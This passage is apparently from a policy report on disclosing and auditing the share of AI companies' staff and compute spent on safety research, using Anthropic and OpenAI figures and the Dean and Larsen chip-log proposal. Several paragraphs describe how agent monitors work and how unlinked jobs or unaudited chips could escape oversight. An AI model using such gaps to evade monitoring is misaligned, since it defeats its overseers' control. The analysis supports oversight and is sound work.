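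|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking research | 45 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 40 |
| Product safety | 45 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 60 |
| Security and misuse response | 40 | 14 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 50 |

Company A could use the totals alone to announce that its safety staff had grown by 15%, from 130 to 150. The breakdown shows that forward-looking research shrank despite eight hires, because ten researchers left the company and five moved to other work. Outsiders learned of similar changes at OpenAI only from former employees.

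The proportion of technical staff working on safety also depends on how fast the company grows. If it had 800 technical staff at the start of the year, the proportion in forward-looking research fell from 5.6% to 4%, and the proportion under the broadest definition fell from 16.3% to 15%, even though the number of people covered by that definition rose. Readers can calculate these changes only if the company publishes its total technical staff for both dates.

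Some companies will say, as Z.ai did in 2025, that such numbers are confidential. Rivals can already learn a lot about a safety team from its publications and its members' online profiles, so disclosure would probably do little commercial harm. A worried company could round each number to the nearest ten. That would hide individual moves and small projects, but a reader could still tell a team of 40 from a team of 150.

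## Measuring safety compute and checking the figure

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety research had used about 6% of its R&D compute in the week of July 13–20. The estimate appeared in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also measures how much of the company's research AI now does and how closely the company oversees its AI agents. Unlike OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute, the estimate covers compute already used, and it comes with dates and a stated total.

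### How Anthropic reached 6%

Anthropic calls the 6% conservative because it counted mixed-purpose work as capabilities work and left out the classifiers that detect misuse, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. If mixed-purpose work took, say, another 10% of R&D compute, the safety share could be anywhere from 6% to 16%, depending on how much of that work counted as safety research. A company can let readers decide how much to count by reporting mixed-purpose work separately.

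Anthropic also warned that a share of compute doesn't capture its whole effort on safety.

The short period is a bigger weakness. Suppose a company normally uses 100 units of R&D compute a week, six of them for safety research. If it starts a training run that needs another 50 units a week, its safety share falls to 4%, even though safety research still gets six units. A company that chooses the week afterwards can also pick a flattering one. There is no sign that Anthropic did, but it published the July figure two months later, and its measure of AI's role in research covers August instead. Fixing the dates in advance or publishing a figure for every week of the quarter would remove the doubt.

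The 6% is a share of R&D compute. Gan's analysis of Anthropic's accounts attributed at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 to paying customers. If customers used 27% of compute in July and R&D used the rest, the 6% would be about 4.4% of all compute. Idle chips and misuse classifiers would lower that figure by reducing R&D's share.

Press accounts disagree about what a second figure published by Anthropic, 12%, measures. IT之家 reports that safety research took 12% of the compute used for AI-driven R&D, research that AI systems largely carry out themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven R&D took 12% of all R&D compute, so the figure would not measure safety work. It adds that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents. A company considering such a limit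 would want to know the agents' current share, which slightly favors EconoTimes' reading. The 6% figure is the same under both readings, so it is safer to cite.

### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

A month before Anthropic's estimate, OpenAI published a figure that sounds much larger. Constantin reports that the new monitoring system OpenAI had started running on its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute that work uses. The 20% is a proportion of the monitored work, so it is not the share of the company's total compute spent on safety. If a company uses 1,000 units of compute and monitors the riskiest 200, monitoring adds 40 units, or 3.8% of the new total of 1,040.

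Designing and testing a monitor is research, but running one isn't. Running it takes most of the compute, and the amount grows with the amount of risky work. If the same company doubled its risky work to 400 units within the original 1,000, monitoring would take 80 units, or 7.4% of the new total. Counting monitoring as safety research would let a company raise its safety share by increasing its risky work.

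OpenAI announced the system together with a slowdown. It paused reinforcement-learning training, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. A pause like this can raise the safety share without any extra safety research, because total R&D compute falls unless other projects use the chips. A report covering only those two weeks could have made OpenAI look unusually committed to safety research.

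Anthropic also monitors its own agents. One system checks their actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, IT之家 reports. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. Like the safeguards on customer use, this monitoring should be reported separately in a disclosure.

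### From chip logs to percentages

Dean and Larsen's November 2026 proposal sets out a procedure that companies could repeat for every report. It starts with a database of all the compute a company uses, measured in hours of chip time. Each entry records who ran the job, when, and on what type of chip. Entries for research jobs also identify the code and data. Entries for work done by a model record which model ran and how much text it processed, and usually include a transcript. There would be no transcript to check for some customers, because their agreements bar the company from keeping their data.

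The log also links related jobs. If an AI agent inside the company launches a training experiment, the experiment's entry refers back to the agent. A monitoring job's entry refers to the work it monitors. Agents now start many jobs that no person requested individually, so without these links a reviewer might see a harmless-looking coding session and miss the large experiment it started.

The company then converts time on different chips to a common unit, such as an hour on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The conversion rate can change the result considerably. Suppose safety researchers use 300 hours on old chips while everyone else uses 700 hours on new ones. If a new chip counts as two old ones, the safety share is 17.6%. If it counts as three, the share is 12.5%. Both rates may be defensible, because a new chip may be twice as fast for one kind of job and three times as fast for another.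 Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the rates they use. A company should also apply new rates to its earlier figures, or readers could mistake a change of method for a change in priorities.

Dean and Larsen would then have a mix of AI systems and people classify the compute. They count compute as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments to improve algorithms, producing and filtering training data, training stronger models, and using AI inside the company to support any of these. Their definition of the remaining R&D allows "minimal" effects on capabilities, so a project with a very small effect could fit both definitions. A company would therefore need to set a threshold.

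Anthropic's rule for mixed-purpose work follows the same approach, as does Westover and Sheffield's rule that doubtful work counts as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield also want a definition simple enough that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to apply it. They point out that classifying everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all their requirements, but would leave no compute for safety research or for giving the public access to models. If their own definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work, narrow product development or both. Dropping the safety exemption would still allow a regulator to limit capabilities compute, but it would make a safety share impossible to calculate because safety research would be counted in the capabilities total.

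The exemption for product development could also lead readers to mistake product work for safety research if a company publishes only "capabilities" and "other" as categories. Dean and Larsen treat R&D with minimal effects on capabilities as safety research, but under Westover and Sheffield's definition, some of it could be work on a product feature. The person or AI system classifying R&D therefore needs at least four labels: capabilities, mixed-purpose, safety and product.

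An AI system that classifies a developer's jobs could make the same mistakes the developer would, especially if the developer trained it. Anthropic already relies on its own model for a related measure, an estimate of how much of its research AI does. It had Claude study a catalog of tasks drawn from internal records, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated each task was. Using AI makes sense when there are millions of jobs to label. But people outside the company should classify a random sample without seeing Claude's labels, and the company should publish how often the two sets of labels differ.

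The last part of the calculation is idle compute, which includes spare chips kept to replace broken ones, machines that are down, and new racks not yet in use. Companies should report it even though it does nothing for safety or capabilities, because leaving it out shrinks the total and raises the safety share.

### One disclosure, several safety shares

The invented company in Dean and Larsen's proposal uses 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D, 19% to serve customers, 4% for other R&D and 4% for safeguard classifiers. Another 2% both serves customers and feeds into training, for instance because the company trains on the conversations, and the remaining 7% is idle. The caption on the blog edition describes the 2% as part of the 19%, but the figures add up to 100% only if the two are separate.

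If all the other R&D is safety research, the same disclosure supports at least six safety shares:

| What counts as safety | What it is divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Other R&D (4) | All compute (100) | 4% |
| Other R&D (4) | All compute except idle chips (93) | 4.3% |
| Other R&D (4) | R&D and customer use fed into training (70) | 5.7% |
| Other R&D (4) | R&D (68) | 5.9% |
| Other R&D and classifiers (8) | All compute (100) | 8% |
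| Other R&D and classifiers (8) | R&D and classifiers (72) | 11.1% |

The 5.9% figure is the most comparable to Anthropic's 6%, because both exclude classifiers and use R&D as the total. The example is invented, so the similarity doesn't help confirm Anthropic's estimate.

A company that counts classifiers as safety has to add their compute to both the safety figure and the total. Adding it only to the safety figure would give 8 divided by 68, or 11.8%, which isn't a valid share because the safety figure would include compute that the total leaves out.

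The choice of total matters even more if a company cuts its capabilities work. In a second version of the example, Dean and Larsen reduce capabilities R&D to 19% of compute and raise other R&D to 11%. Safety research then grows from 4% to 11% of all compute, nearly a threefold increase. Its share of R&D rises more than sixfold, from 5.9% to 36.7%, mostly because capabilities R&D has shrunk. A reader who saw only the R&D share would greatly overestimate the increase in safety compute.

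R&D compute is still usually the better total for comparing companies, because companies account for customer compute differently. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for some customers on their own cloud services. According to the *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, Anthropic books all the revenue from these sales and pays for the compute, while OpenAI, before 2026, booked only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. If two companies each use four units of compute for safety, 96 for everything else they run themselves, and 25 through cloud partners, the one that counts the partners' chips has a safety share of 3.2% and the one that leaves them out has a share of 4%. Epoch AI notes that developers may be unable to move the cloud partners' compute to research, which is a good reason to exclude it or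 report it separately.

### What a reader needs besides the percentages

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a report every two weeks. Each report would explain the company's methods, estimate the error rate and list discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category. The company would pick these at random, with projects that used more compute having a higher chance of selection.

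Checking the sample takes little work and can catch bad labels. If capabilities projects accounted for 10% of the compute in that category, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one. If they accounted for only 2%, the chance would be about 45%, but the samples in later reports would soon include one. These odds assume that a reader could recognize a capabilities project from its description. "Experiments on model reliability" would be too vague, so each description should state what the project changed or measured and whether a commercial model uses the results. The auditor should draw the sample, because the company could leave out awkward projects.

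Public reports every two weeks would reveal sudden changes, but they would also show competitors when a big training run begins. A reasonable compromise is for companies to give auditors the two-week figures and publish quarterly averages with the highest and lowest two-week values. The public would then see how much the share varied without learning exactly when it changed.

### The auditor's two tasks

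Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development. That is true of the number of chip hours, but deciding which hours went to safety research takes judgment, even when the log is accurate.

According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm both that the company used the compute in its records as it reported and that it didn't use any other compute. A mistake on either point could make the safety share wrong. In the example above, safety research is 4 of 68 units of R&D. If the company had another 20 units of capabilities R&D outside its records, the true share would be 4 of 88, or 4.5% instead of 5.9%, even if every label in the log was correct.

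An auditor can do the first task by tracing a sample of jobs from the published total back to the code, the data and the person responsible. The second task requires evidence from outside the log. An auditor could compare the recorded chip hours with chip purchases, cloud bills and data centers' electricity use, and ask suppliers to confirm the numbers. Outsiders can't do this well on their own. Even Epoch AI, which specializes in such estimates, says it lacks a great estimate of how much compute each leading developer uses.

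Lifland wants verified disclosures mainly because almost any attempt to slow AI development depends on them. If a regulator required companies to wait before using a new model for their own research, it would need to distinguish internal use from customer use and make sure the company wasn't running the model on uninspected chips. A rule requiring companies to monitor their agents has the same weakness, since a company could monitor only the agents an auditor can see. Lifland adds that delaying only large training runs would let better algorithms and methods accumulate, which could cause a sudden jump when training resumed. Preventing that would mean limiting research compute too, so someone would have to measure it.

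The argument is persuasive for rules that restrict what companies may do with their chips, though Lifland says his confidence in it is medium. A company that only wants to publish its safety share could start by having an auditor check the totals against financial records and review all the large safety projects, without tracking every job in every data center.

The safety share, however, needs more precise classification. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to evade it. They estimate that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even then. If they mean 6% of all compute, an auditor could easily tell a company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D from one that uses 19%. But the same error would be larger than the example company's entire 4% for safety research. Reclassifying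 two percentage points from capabilities to safety would reduce the capabilities figure by 3% and increase the safety figure by half. The auditor should therefore report a separate error range for the safety share and spend extra time on the projects in that category.

### Who would do the audit, and where the figures would go

Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. It says the evaluators will verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as those it published in September. If they get the underlying compute records, they could check the next estimate of the share of compute spent on safety as well as track it.

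An outside auditor can see evidence that a developer keeps from the public, as a recent review of Anthropic shows. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

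Compute auditors need at least the same rights. They can keep project names and the timing of training runs confidential, but the company should not be able to remove the safety share, the definition behind it or the auditor's objections. Otherwise the public would see only the figures the company was happy to release.

The six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Nothing public so far indicates that they will examine compute. An auditor hired to review safety procedures might never see the chip logs, so a company that wants an auditor to check the share of its compute spent on safety should write both of Lifland's tasks into the contract.

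Dean and Larsen expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers more carefully when filing them carries legal liability, first under SB 53 and later in financial reports or under a dedicated regulation. But executives could still lie, employees could mislead them, and a company could stretch its definitions without saying anything false. Dean and Larsen therefore recommend that companies explicitly deny the most worrying practices in each report, such as doing research on compute that the report doesn't cover. A specific denial is easier to test than a percentage and, if false, harder to excuse as a difference of opinion.

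Financial reports would suit some developers better than others. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, so it could report the percentage of its compute spent on safety to investors alongside its compute costs. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose financial reports cover a much larger business, so readers would learn little about its AI research from a percentage for the whole group. A dedicated regulation could require the figure from every developer, whether or not it sells shares, and specify the definition, the dates and the auditor's access.
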